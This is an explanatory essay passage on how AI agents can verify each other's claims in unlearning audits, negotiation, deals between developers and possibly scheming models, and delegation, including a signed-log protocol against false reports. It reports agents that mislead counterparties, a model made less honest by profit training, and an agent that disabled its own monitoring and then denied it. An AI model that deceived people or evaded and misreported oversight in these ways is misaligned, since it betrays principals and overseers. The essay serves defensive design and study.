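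*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights alone. Each training step changes the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose the record to be forgotten would raise a certain weight by 4, and the other example in its batch would leave it unchanged. The weight rises by 2, as it would with two other records that would raise it by 1 and by 3. The same final weights can therefore come from training with or without the record.

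A training log does not solve the problem, because the model's owner can replace one batch with another in the log. A verifier who recomputes that step will get the right result, although the model has not changed. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) argues that verifiers can detect existing forgeries because they don't match the original steps closely enough. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning designed to resist two known kinds of forgery. Neither paper refutes the main argument that an auditor has to check the process that produced the weights.

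Even perfect unlearning removes only the influence of certain data. An agent that has forgotten a forum post about a flaw can find the flaw again by reading the program.

### Ignorance by construction

If no test of a finished system can prove ignorance, a developer might prove that the information never reached it. The simplest such proof relies on time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* observes that a model with fixed weights can't know about anything that happened after its release unless someone adds the news to its instructions. An operator that publishes a commitment to the weights today can later prove that the model ran on those weights and disclose its full input. A skeptic can then be sure that the model did not know next month's share prices, although it may have predicted them.

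For older information, the developer could commit to the training set and prove that the model was trained on nothing else. To show that a document is missing, the developer could commit to a sorted list of the documents' hashes, prove that the list is in order, and reveal the two adjacent hashes that the missing document's hash would fall between. But hashes match only exact copies, so this certifies only that one exact text is absent. To certify ignorance of a fact, someone must search the whole set for every way of stating it.

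The developer must also account for every route by which information could enter the model. A model that starts from another model's weights inherits what they contain. Thudi and colleagues cite work showing that the order of the training examples can by itself teach a model behavior that is absent from the data. The developer should therefore derive both the starting weights and the order from a public random number. Proofs of training could in principle cover all of this, but the systems described earlier prove only fine-tuning.

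Information is hard to keep out of a model, even one trained only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on text from before 1931, using a filter to remove anachronisms. The model still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The researchers list several ways modern facts can get in, including wrong dates in library records, later introductions to old books, and text-recognition software that invents modern details while transcribing a page.

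In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on books and records up to 1913, then taught it to follow instructions with answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents. One version still showed knowledge of about seven (0.6%) of 1,168 later events. They traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes that a library had filed under the year their series began.

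The actual leakage may be greater, because this version showed knowledge of only 20.3% of the events before 1914. If it recalls leaked events equally often, information about roughly 3% of the later events got into its training data. Any test of ignorance also needs to include things the system ought to know. When Qian and colleagues tested several small models trained up to fixed dates, the models did no better than chance even on facts from before those dates, so their failure on later facts was not evidence that the cutoffs had worked.

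Such models are becoming more useful. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained 12 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with 1.3 billion weights each. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion weights and came close to Gemma 3 4B and the first LLaMA 7B on tests of common sense and language. Its models are still far below those that companies use to look for flaws.

An agent also learns from what it reads while it works, so a certificate of its ignorance needs a complete log of what reached it after training. One entry is enough to prove that the agent opened a file, but proving that it never saw a certain forum post takes every entry. If the log lists 9,999 of the 10,000 pages the agent read, the post may have been on the missing one, and a dishonest operator would omit that page. Ordinary agent logs therefore can't prove that an agent never saw something. The agent would have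 to run in a sealed environment where everything it reads passes through a recorder that the operator does not control.

### "I have told nobody else"

This part of the agent's message is about what other people and systems don't know, so the company would need a complete record of what the agent sent to check it. Without that record, the company can't verify the claim, and the operator has an incentive to make it even if it is false, because it wants the fee.

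A trusted execution environment could supply part of the evidence. Suppose the agent runs inside one, its only outgoing connection leads to the company, and the hardware signs an attestation of both facts. The company then has good evidence that this run of the agent sent its findings to nobody else, provided that the hardware is secure. But an operator who also has the file can run a copy of the model on it outside the hardware, perhaps with the same random seed, and get the same report to sell elsewhere. Even an accurate attestation covers only the first run, so the company could not use it to detect the second.

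The company can prevent this only if it controls the file. It could encrypt the file so that only the sealed environment can read it, let the report leave only in a form that the company alone can decrypt, and have the hardware delete everything afterwards. The attestation would then cover every copy of the report except the company's own. It still would not rule out that others know of the flaw, since an employee or an earlier intruder may have found it independently.

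In the original example, the agent read the file on the operator's own machine, and the company had arranged none of this before the message arrived, so no certificate created afterwards can rule out an earlier disclosure. The company could withhold part of the fee and pay it only if no attack occurs before the repair is ready, which would give the operator a reason to keep quiet from then on. The company should still schedule the repair as if someone else already knew.

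## Negotiation between AI agents

The software company may use its own AI agent to do its buying. That agent then deals with a seller's agent whose operator earns more if the company's agent believes the seller's claims. The company's agent therefore has little reason to believe those claims without support, so the trade may depend on evidence.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the seller's agent offers a dataset for $60. The data is worth $100 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the two cases are equally likely. On average it is worth $50, so a buyer without further evidence expects to lose $10 and declines. If the data is good, both sides miss a trade they would have wanted.

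Now suppose a check passes every good dataset and 10% of bad ones, and the buyer pays only after a pass. Its expected gain is

0.5 × ($100 − $60) − 0.5 × 0.10 × $60 = $20 − $3 = $17

The buyer should therefore pay at most $17 for the check. A perfect check would be worth $20, only $3 more.

A seller may value the check more than the buyer does. If copying the data costs nothing, a seller who knows the data is good gains $60 from the check, while a seller of bad data expects to gain $6. If each check costs the seller $10, only sellers of good data will ask for one. The fee deters sellers of bad data only if someone actually runs the check.

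These figures assume a single attempt. A seller who can alter bad data slightly and retry in private has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts. The buyer's expected gain then falls from $17 to about 50 cents, and an eleventh attempt turns it into a loss. This also hurts honest sellers, because a buyer who suspects many attempts will turn down good data too.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and show only some of the results. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could benefit from picking among them, the sender always does worse than if it could run only the one test. A seller of good data therefore has a reason to let the buyer run the test.

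### What changes when both sides are AI systems

Whoever controls a software agent can restart it from a saved state, with no memory of what happened since. A data seller can therefore let a buyer question several copies of its agent about where the data came from and which records are missing. Copies that invent details may contradict each other if they cannot communicate. The buyer learns less if they agree, since identical copies may repeat the same lie.

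Restarts can also hurt the skeptic. Suppose the buyer's agent has a secret price limit between $0 and $100 and accepts any offer below it. A seller who can reach fresh copies of the agent offers the data to one copy at $50, then to another at $75 if the first accepted or $25 if it refused, and keeps halving the range this way. Seven offers are enough to find the limit to within a dollar. The buyer can prevent this by keeping a record outside the model of all offers and limiting the number of sessions.

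A negotiator can use a copy of the other side's weights to rehearse. The buyer could give its copy of the seller's model datasets it knows to be good or bad and count how often the model labels them good. If the model labels all the good ones and 40% of the bad ones as good, that label raises the probability that the data is good from 50% to 71%. The buyer then expects to gain $8 from buying whenever the seller's agent labels the data good, without any other check. But this works only if the copy has the same instructions as the real agent, and the seller writes those. A seller with a copy of the buyer's model can privately test thousands of sales messages on it and send the one that works best.

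Each agent also acts for an operator, the person or organization that gives it instructions. An operator who knows the data is bad can withhold this from its agent. The agent then honestly writes that it knows of no defect, and neither repeated questions nor a lie probe will reveal one. The buyer should therefore also ask the operator for a statement, and ask what the agent was able to examine.

An agent may also misjudge what its own principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, and agents based on Claude traded the books on their behalf after a five-minute chat about their tastes. An agent's ranking of the books matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. Anthropic also found that the choice of model affected an agent's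 results more than its instructions did, which gives a counterparty another reason to want proof of which model it faces.

Finally, text that contains no evidence may still persuade an agent. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation but also used tactics unique to bargaining between agents. A skeptical agent's principal can limit the damage from such persuasion by enforcing the price limit and the required data check in ordinary software that no message can change.

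### Proving an observation and proving a rule

Fixed limits can also block good trades. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models two agents that estimate an item's value from different data. The seller's principal promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value, as the seller's agent estimates it. The buyer's principal demands a share σ of the value, as the buyer's agent estimates it. If the two estimates are *m*ₛ and *m*ᵦ, the agents can trade only if

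(1 − η) × mₛ ≤ (1 − σ) × mᵦ

Even if both principals choose 20%, there is no trade whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's.

Suppose a dataset is worth either $1,000 or $3,000, with even odds. Each agent privately gets a high or low reading of the dataset's value. The seller's reading is right 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%, as in one of Xie's illustrations. Both readings are high. The seller's agent estimates the value at $2,560 and asks for 80% of that, or $2,048. The buyer's agent, going only by its own reading, estimates $2,440 and can pay at most $1,952, so it refuses.

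If the seller's agent proves it had a high reading, the buyer's estimate rises to $2,802 and its limit to $2,242, and the trade goes through. Proof that the seller's agent followed its 20% rule would not change the buyer's own reading of the data.

In another dispute, the buyer's agent might accept the estimate but suspect that the seller's agent broke its rule to charge this customer more. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would settle this dispute, while more evidence about the data would not help. Xie concludes that verification can restore trade only if it covers the disputed claim.

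The two proofs can also overlap. If the buyer knows for certain which rule the seller's agent follows, a separate proof of the reading adds nothing, because the buyer can work out the reading from the price. A low reading would have led to a price of $1,152.

If the buyer's reading is low, proof of the seller's high reading raises the buyer's limit to only $1,727. To reach a deal, the buyer's agent would also have to prove its low reading, so that both agents estimated $2,159 and the seller's rule gave a price of $1,727. If the seller's principal offers a 10% share and the buyer's principal demands 20%, they will disagree even after both proofs have brought the estimates together.

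Proof can also change the limits that principals set. In one of Xie's numerical examples, an item is worth 1 or 3, and the buyer's principal demands 25% of the value when the seller's agent can secretly charge any price. Once the seller can prove a limit on its agent's pricing, it commits to the lower of two prices, and the buyer's principal demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of the proof. The example shows that this outcome is possible, but the paper reports no experiments that would show how common it is.

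Sellers may supply too little proof because they don't benefit from what the buyer saves on inspection. They may also supply too much proof that mainly justifies a higher price.

### Disclosure on conditions

To prove what it knows, an agent may have to reveal information the other side could use against it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment to use the information in a certain way.

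In their example, two countries dispute territory, here worth 1 in total. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Suppose each side loses 0.1 by going to war, and country 2 has a 70% chance of winning the territory if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war, and a weak one 0.2. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 refuses that offer, and the two sides lose 0.2 in total by fighting.

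Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defenses. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, just enough to prevent war, and also attack the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore prefers war to inspection.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself not to attack and to offer 0.7 if country 2 is strong. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. An AI agent could face the same problem if it can prove a fact about itself only by showing its source code or weights, which may also reveal how to exploit it.

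DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can reach any feasible agreement that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it. This includes every efficient agreement, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The agents need:

- disclosures that cannot be false;
- binding commitments that the other side can read;
- the ability to make disclosure depend on those commitments;
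- a way to punish an agent that departs from the plan, without disclosing anything to it.

If nobody can verify the disclosures, a weak country 2 will also claim to be strong and collect 0.7. The only agreements that still work are those in which nobody gains by misrepresenting themselves, and these may all be inefficient. Similarly, in the dataset trade, a seller might offer to reveal its test results if the buyer commits to paying $60 if the data passes, but a seller who can invent the results will make the same offer for bad data.

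If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would not need conditions. A zero-knowledge proof could make this possible when a computer can check the property being proved.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how two programs could implement conditional disclosure by simulating each other. Each program usually cooperates only if its simulation of the other does. Because each simulation contains another, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability to end the chain. If that probability is 1%, the chain takes about 100 steps on average, and a cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation about once in 100 games.

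The programs must not be able to tell that they are in a simulation, or they could cooperate there and cheat in the real game. This is a problem for language models, which may recognize a test. Two agents with identical weights may also have different instructions, so comparing weights isn't enough for one agent to predict what the other will do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation, which the systems of 2022 could not reach.

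### How language models bargain

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate over goods from Craigslist and Amazon using only words and offers. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, for each of 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the listings, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side.

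The table shows how much of the available gain each model captured when a profitable deal was possible, and how often it sold at a loss when none was.

| Model | Share of gain as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Sold at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

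Most of the sales made at a loss involved o3 as the buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the impossible cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, although their instructions strictly forbade it. A limit that exists only in a model's prompt is therefore weaker than one that software enforces. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The results also show why it helps to know which model is on the other side. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. A buyer quoted $300 could have guessed a minimum of about $100 if the seller was o3 and $150 if it was one of the others, though individual cases varied.

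Bergemann and colleagues measured prices but not honesty. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured both, in negotiations over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargaining against itself. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range within which its opponent's limit fell.

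A judge model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. The averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, so these agents were typically misleading but rarely told outright lies. In one negotiation, a seller whose minimum price was $1.29 offered $1.95, about 51% more, as a "fair price". The less-informed agents were slightly too trusting. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models tested, which is a reason for some caution about the exact scores.

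The misleading statements brought no advantage. In every model, the less-informed agent captured 58% to 70% of the gain, although theory predicts an advantage for the informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the less-informed agent's ambitious offers drew the other side toward them. A counterparty therefore can't assume that an agent will be honest just because lying would gain it nothing.

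Training for profit made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, better at bargaining but less honest. After training as a seller, it raised prices by 35% to 47% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. A buyer would have learned little about the trained model's honesty from a test of the original model.

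How often agents seem to lie also depends on what counts as a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a game in which only the seller knows whether an item is good, flawed or bad. Its judge counts a statement as false only if it is a flat claim that contradicts the agent's private facts or its earlier messages, such as denying a known defect or inventing a rival buyer. Hedged and subjective statements don't count. A buyer can use the same distinction by asking the seller's agent to state the important points flatly, in a signed record. For example, the buyer can attach a deposit to the claim "The data has no known gaps", but not to "I think you'll be happy with the quality."

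### When the AI is the skeptic

If an AI agent bargains on a machine the other side controls, the other side may be able to alter every input the agent receives. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes a similar problem for developers who want to make a deal with a model whose goals conflict with theirs. The developers control so much of what the model sees and remembers that it has little reason to believe their promises. They could show it a forged contract, or erase its memory of a promise they broke.

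Developers must offer a model more if it doubts they will keep their promises. If cooperating means giving up something the model values at 10, and it sees a 20% chance that the developers will deliver, they must promise something it values at more than 50. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also concludes that developers would have to offer more generous terms to make up for this risk. But a larger promise is not evidence of sincerity, because developers who don't intend to keep it can make it just as easily.

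A model can check some evidence without trusting whoever sent it. If it can multiply two factors or follow a short proof without outside tools, it can be sure of the result. It can verify mathematical claims this way, but not whether the developers will pay.

A digital signature could let the model check that an outside party, such as a law firm, signed the contract. The firm might sign with a secret key, and the model could check the signature against a public key it learned in training. The developers could not forge the signature, but they could alter a tool's answer, so the model would have to do the arithmetic itself. They could also have planted a false key in the training data, though they would have had to plan this before training.

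A valid signature may also belong to an old contract that the parties have since canceled. To guard against this, the verifier usually picks a fresh random number and has the law firm sign it together with the contract. When the verifier is a model, developers who control its random seed can defeat this check by restarting the model so that it picks the same number as before, then showing it the old signature.

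A model with free access to the internet is harder to deceive than one that sees only short, edited texts, because it can compare many sources and the developers would have to fake all of them consistently.

Developers can also make their honest offers easier to recognize. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to let models trust a company when it makes an honest offer. Suppose a company sends 99 fake offers as tests for every real one, so an offer has a 1% chance of being real. If the company puts a reserved phrase in every real offer and in only one of every 1,000 fake ones, an offer with the phrase has a 91% chance of being real. If the phrase appears in one of every ten fake offers, that chance is only 9%. The model still needs some other way to learn that the company follows the policy.

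*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that the parties can verifiably complete soon, since these need less trust. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* instead considers deals in which a model behaves safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and the developers pay it later if they can verify that it did.

The developers have reason to be skeptical too. If they pay a model for admitting that its goals conflict with theirs, a model without conflicting goals can earn the same payment by confessing falsely. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for the admission and more for convincing evidence, but warns that a model telling the truth may have no such evidence.

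## Delegation between AI agents

Once the software company has bought the flaw report, its own agent may hire another agent to repair the program. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), such delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. The company's agent has to decide whether to believe the repair agent when it says "I can fix this" before the work, and "I fixed it, and the tests passed" afterwards. Nobody can check the first statement before the attempt, because it is a forecast. The second describes events that have already happened on a computer, so another party may have recorded them.

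### What an Agent Card declares

Agents from different companies can find and call each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file. *A2A agent cards* (specification.website) lists the agent's name, version, network addresses and skills among the required fields. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and tags. No required field gives the agent's success rate.

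A card can also carry a digital signature. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that the signature ties the card's contents to a key, so a client can detect a card that someone has altered or replaced. Such a card could otherwise send the client to the wrong server. But the signature proves only who signed the card. An agent that has never repaired a program can still validly sign a card that lists "repairs memory errors" as a skill.

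*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that such cards are cheap talk and will drive out reliable agents. Callers can't tell good agents from bad ones, so they treat every agent that lists a skill as average. Operators then earn nothing extra for spending money on reliability, so they stop. In Mittal's simulation, agents are right 92% of the time if their operators invest in reliability and 55% if they don't. With unverified cards, the share of operators that invest falls from half to nearly zero. When faking competence costs an operator more than it earns them, most operators keep investing and callers get close to 92% reliability. Mittal chose the simulation's inputs, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence about real markets.

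The proposed remedy is a card that lists a success rate, the test behind it, the number of tasks, the date, the model version and an expiry date. An outside evaluator would publish a record of the test so that anyone could rerun it. If the operator changed the model, the old evidence would lapse.

### How well agents forecast their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it solved the task and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Every model predicted a success rate above 50%, even after seeing its own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior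 and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem.

Experience within a single task did not reliably help either. On longer programming tasks, every Claude Sonnet model that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as it worked.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked models for forecasts on 93 fairly easy repairs before they attempted them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts on 100 harder tasks and had a fresh copy of the same model review each finished repair.

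| Model | Tasks | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | easier, before the attempt | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | easier, before the attempt | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | easier, before the attempt | 63.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | harder, after the attempt | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | harder, after the attempt | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | harder, after the attempt | 73% | 35% |

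Between the two sets of tasks, Claude's success rate fell by 54 points, but its stated confidence fell by only about 16. Part of this gap may be due to when Claude was asked for its confidence. These models are about a year old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. As with question answering, an agent's record on easy tasks is a poor guide to how accurate its confidence is on hard ones.

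Kaddour and colleagues found no sign that models could judge a repair better after finishing it than before starting it. For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews made afterward (an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Midway through a task, the models' confidence often fell, but by about as much in attempts that would succeed as in those that would fail. A delegating agent that canceled work whenever confidence fell would therefore cancel many attempts that would have succeeded.

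Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent by scoring the confidence it stated at each step against the final outcome. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Such forecasts can help a delegating agent decide which tasks to hand over, but they are less useful for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

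### When to accept a bid

Suppose a successful repair is worth *V* to the company and a failed one costs it *L*, for example because the faulty repair reaches customers. The repair agent charges a fee *c* whether or not it succeeds. If its chance of success is *p*, hiring it pays when

pV − (1 − p)L > c

which means

p > (L + c) ÷ (V + L)

If success is worth $2,000, failure costs $3,000 and the fee is $200 either way, the company should hire the agent only if its chance of success is above 64%. An agent that states a 73% chance qualifies, and the company expects to gain $450. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time, like GPT-5.2-Codex on the harder tasks, the company loses $1,450 on average.

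The company can rely less on the forecast by testing the repair before using it. If a test catches every bad repair and reduces the loss to $100, the threshold falls to 14%. The agent that succeeds 35% of the time is then worth hiring, with an expected gain of $435.

An agent that names its own price makes a similar calculation. If the company pays *b* only for success and charges a penalty *P* for failure, an agent whose work costs *c* breaks even when

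b = [c + P(1 − p)] ÷ p

Fradkin and Krishnan turned the models' forecasts into bids with this formula and a penalty of $2. Each bid won if it was below a random price limit between $0 and $1. Excluding the cost of the work, Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% gives a bid of about $0.15, and GPT-5.2's average of 63.2% gives about $1.16. Gemini won 84.6% of the simulated auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both solved 80.6% of the tasks. A buyer that takes the lowest bid will therefore tend to hire overconfident agents.

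*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends basing bids partly on an agent's success rate on similar tasks. When Fradkin and Krishnan added each model's past results to its prompt, the average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but the average profit did not improve. The past results helped the models estimate their overall success rate, but their estimates for individual tasks were still too inaccurate to raise profit. *Agora* (2026) uses calibrated confidence in its auctions and compresses the top of the scale, so an agent gains little by claiming 99% instead of 95%.

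### Evidence that a task was done

After finishing a task, an agent can give a false report that hides a failure a log would reveal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an incident, which OpenAI disclosed in October, in which an agent removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told the user that it had not.

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages to make such reports checkable. The name comes from proof-carrying code, but the evidence consists of signed records, not logical proofs. In the paper's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. It claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a certain website. The protocol works as follows:

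1. Agent A's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that holds the signing keys and records each call in a log that A can't edit.
2. For calls that matter, another program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the log marks the result as A's own report.
3. A attaches the relevant log entries to its message, and the signer signs the whole message.
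4. B checks the signature and the entries against a list of signer keys that it already trusts. It doesn't need to contact A or the signer.

Each entry comes with an inclusion proof, which shows that it belongs to the log. The signer hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs. B can recompute that final hash from the entry and the neighboring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. If A has changed the entry, B's result won't match the signed hash.

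B then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if entries written by someone other than A establish it. It is unproven if A offers no evidence or only its own report, or if B can't tell whether an entry matches the claim. It fails if the evidence doesn't pass verification or doesn't support the claim. If A attaches valid entries for Alice's approval but none for the tests, B accepts the approval as proven and should treat the test result as unproven. A request for $500 fails because it exceeds the limit Alice approved.

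Matching a log entry to a claim is harder than signing the entry. Agents choose the labels of their own tool calls, so A could label a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and cite her answer as approval of the refund. The protocol therefore requires three connected entries: the call, the question put to Alice, and her answer. It also rejects test commands such as "pytest || true", which report success even if every test fails.

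### How the protocol did in its author's benchmark

Ghosh designed the benchmark and works at Cygnux Labs, which built the system. The benchmark contains 712 false messages based on real test runs, file changes and approvals. The protocol accepted 10 of them (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Plain A2A, which does not check such claims, accepted all 712.

All 10 errors involved outdated evidence. In five, the tests had passed but failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten.

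Signed Agent Cards caught none of the 712 false messages, because a lying agent can present a genuine card. Ghosh also modeled three other protocols working together, for signed requests, public logs and payment permissions. The combination still accepted 365 of the false messages. These comparisons used models built from the protocols' specifications, not their actual software.

An earlier version of the system accepted 23 of the benchmark's 687 false messages, including some that used Alice's approval of a smaller refund to justify a larger one. Ghosh corrected those errors and ran the test again. The 1.4% error rate therefore covers only kinds of lies the designer had already considered, and an attacker may think of others.

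Honest senders also need to be able to prove their claims. The protocol proved 76 of 78 honest claims. It failed the other two because the website had returned an error message, although the agent had reached the site as claimed.

### What a signed record cannot show

Anyone who controls the signer or steals its key can invent tool results and approvals, and B will accept them. If the repair agent's operator runs the signer, the company is still taking the operator's word. The company could instead run the signer itself or choose one that neither side controls.

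A record also shows only that something happened, and the result may no longer hold. The company's agent can refuse old evidence, or hash the file it received and compare the result with the hash in the log. For test results, its safest option is to rerun the tests on the exact version it intends to use. It should also choose the tests, since the repair agent could truthfully report that the code passed tests that don't check for the flaw.

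Finally, the protocol can't prove negative claims such as "I changed no other file" or "I have told nobody else", because the sender chooses which entries to show. Ghosh has designed an extension that would attach every entry since the cited event, which would expose a later test failure in the same session. The extension still wouldn't cover anything the agent did outside the signer's view.

### Errors along a chain

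The repair agent may pass part of the job to another agent, which may do the same. If each of five handovers is 98% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all five go right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Mittal gives a less favorable example, in which three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct result only about 61% of the time.

Errors may not be independent, since agents built on similar models often fail on the same tasks. If all five handovers fail on the same 2% of tasks, the chain is still right 98% of the time. But agents that fail on the same tasks are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. If a check at every handover finds half the errors and the agents correct them, five independent handovers are right about 95% of the time.

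Doubt can also disappear as a claim passes from agent to agent. If one agent reports that a repair will probably work and the next passes this on as "the repair works", later agents will treat a guess as a fact. Each agent should therefore pass on the original evidence and say whether the claim was proven, so that the last agent can check the claim without relying on the agents in between.

### Claims that leave no record

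Some claims describe nothing that a third party could log. A log can show that the repair agent received the request and opened the file, but not that it understood the request or read the file carefully. A log also can't confirm claims such as "I considered other solutions" and "I see no further problems". The delegating agent can't certify these claims, but it can test what should follow if they are true.

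The delegating agent can test the claim "I understood the request" by asking about specific cases before the work begins. If the request is to reject files that are too long, it can ask what the repaired program should do with an empty file, a file exactly at the limit, and a file that misstates its own length. If an agent that misunderstood the request would get each case right half the time, it would get all five of five independent cases right about 3% of the time. The delegating agent can also write tests for the finished repair and keep them secret. If the repair passes, it matters less whether the other agent understood the request.

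An agent can test a candidate on tasks with known answers instead of relying on its claim that it can do the work. Suppose the company's agent gives a candidate ten such tasks and allows one mistake. An agent that is right 92% of the time has an 81% chance of passing, and one that is right 55% of the time has about a 2% chance. If both kinds are equally common, a pass raises the probability that the candidate is the better kind from 50% to 97%. Like any track record, the test result applies only to similar tasks and the same model.

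The company can use spot checks to test the agent's claim that it works carefully. It could plant 20 known errors in a file and ask the agent to review it. If the agent finds 18, it probably catches most errors of that kind, although with so few errors its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones.

The company can also ask a second agent to review the work, but agreement between agents may mean little. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict the outcome of a task before the attempt, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling reviewers to look for faults helped. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.24, and its reviews seemed to distinguish good repairs from bad ones better. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered all the estimates,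 and a simple correction based on past results would have done that better. The fault-finding reviews cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small repair an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find faults gave it 25% and pointed out that another part of the program would still leave out the new data. The repair failed. The 25% was only another self-report, but the company's agent could have checked the reported fault by reading the code.
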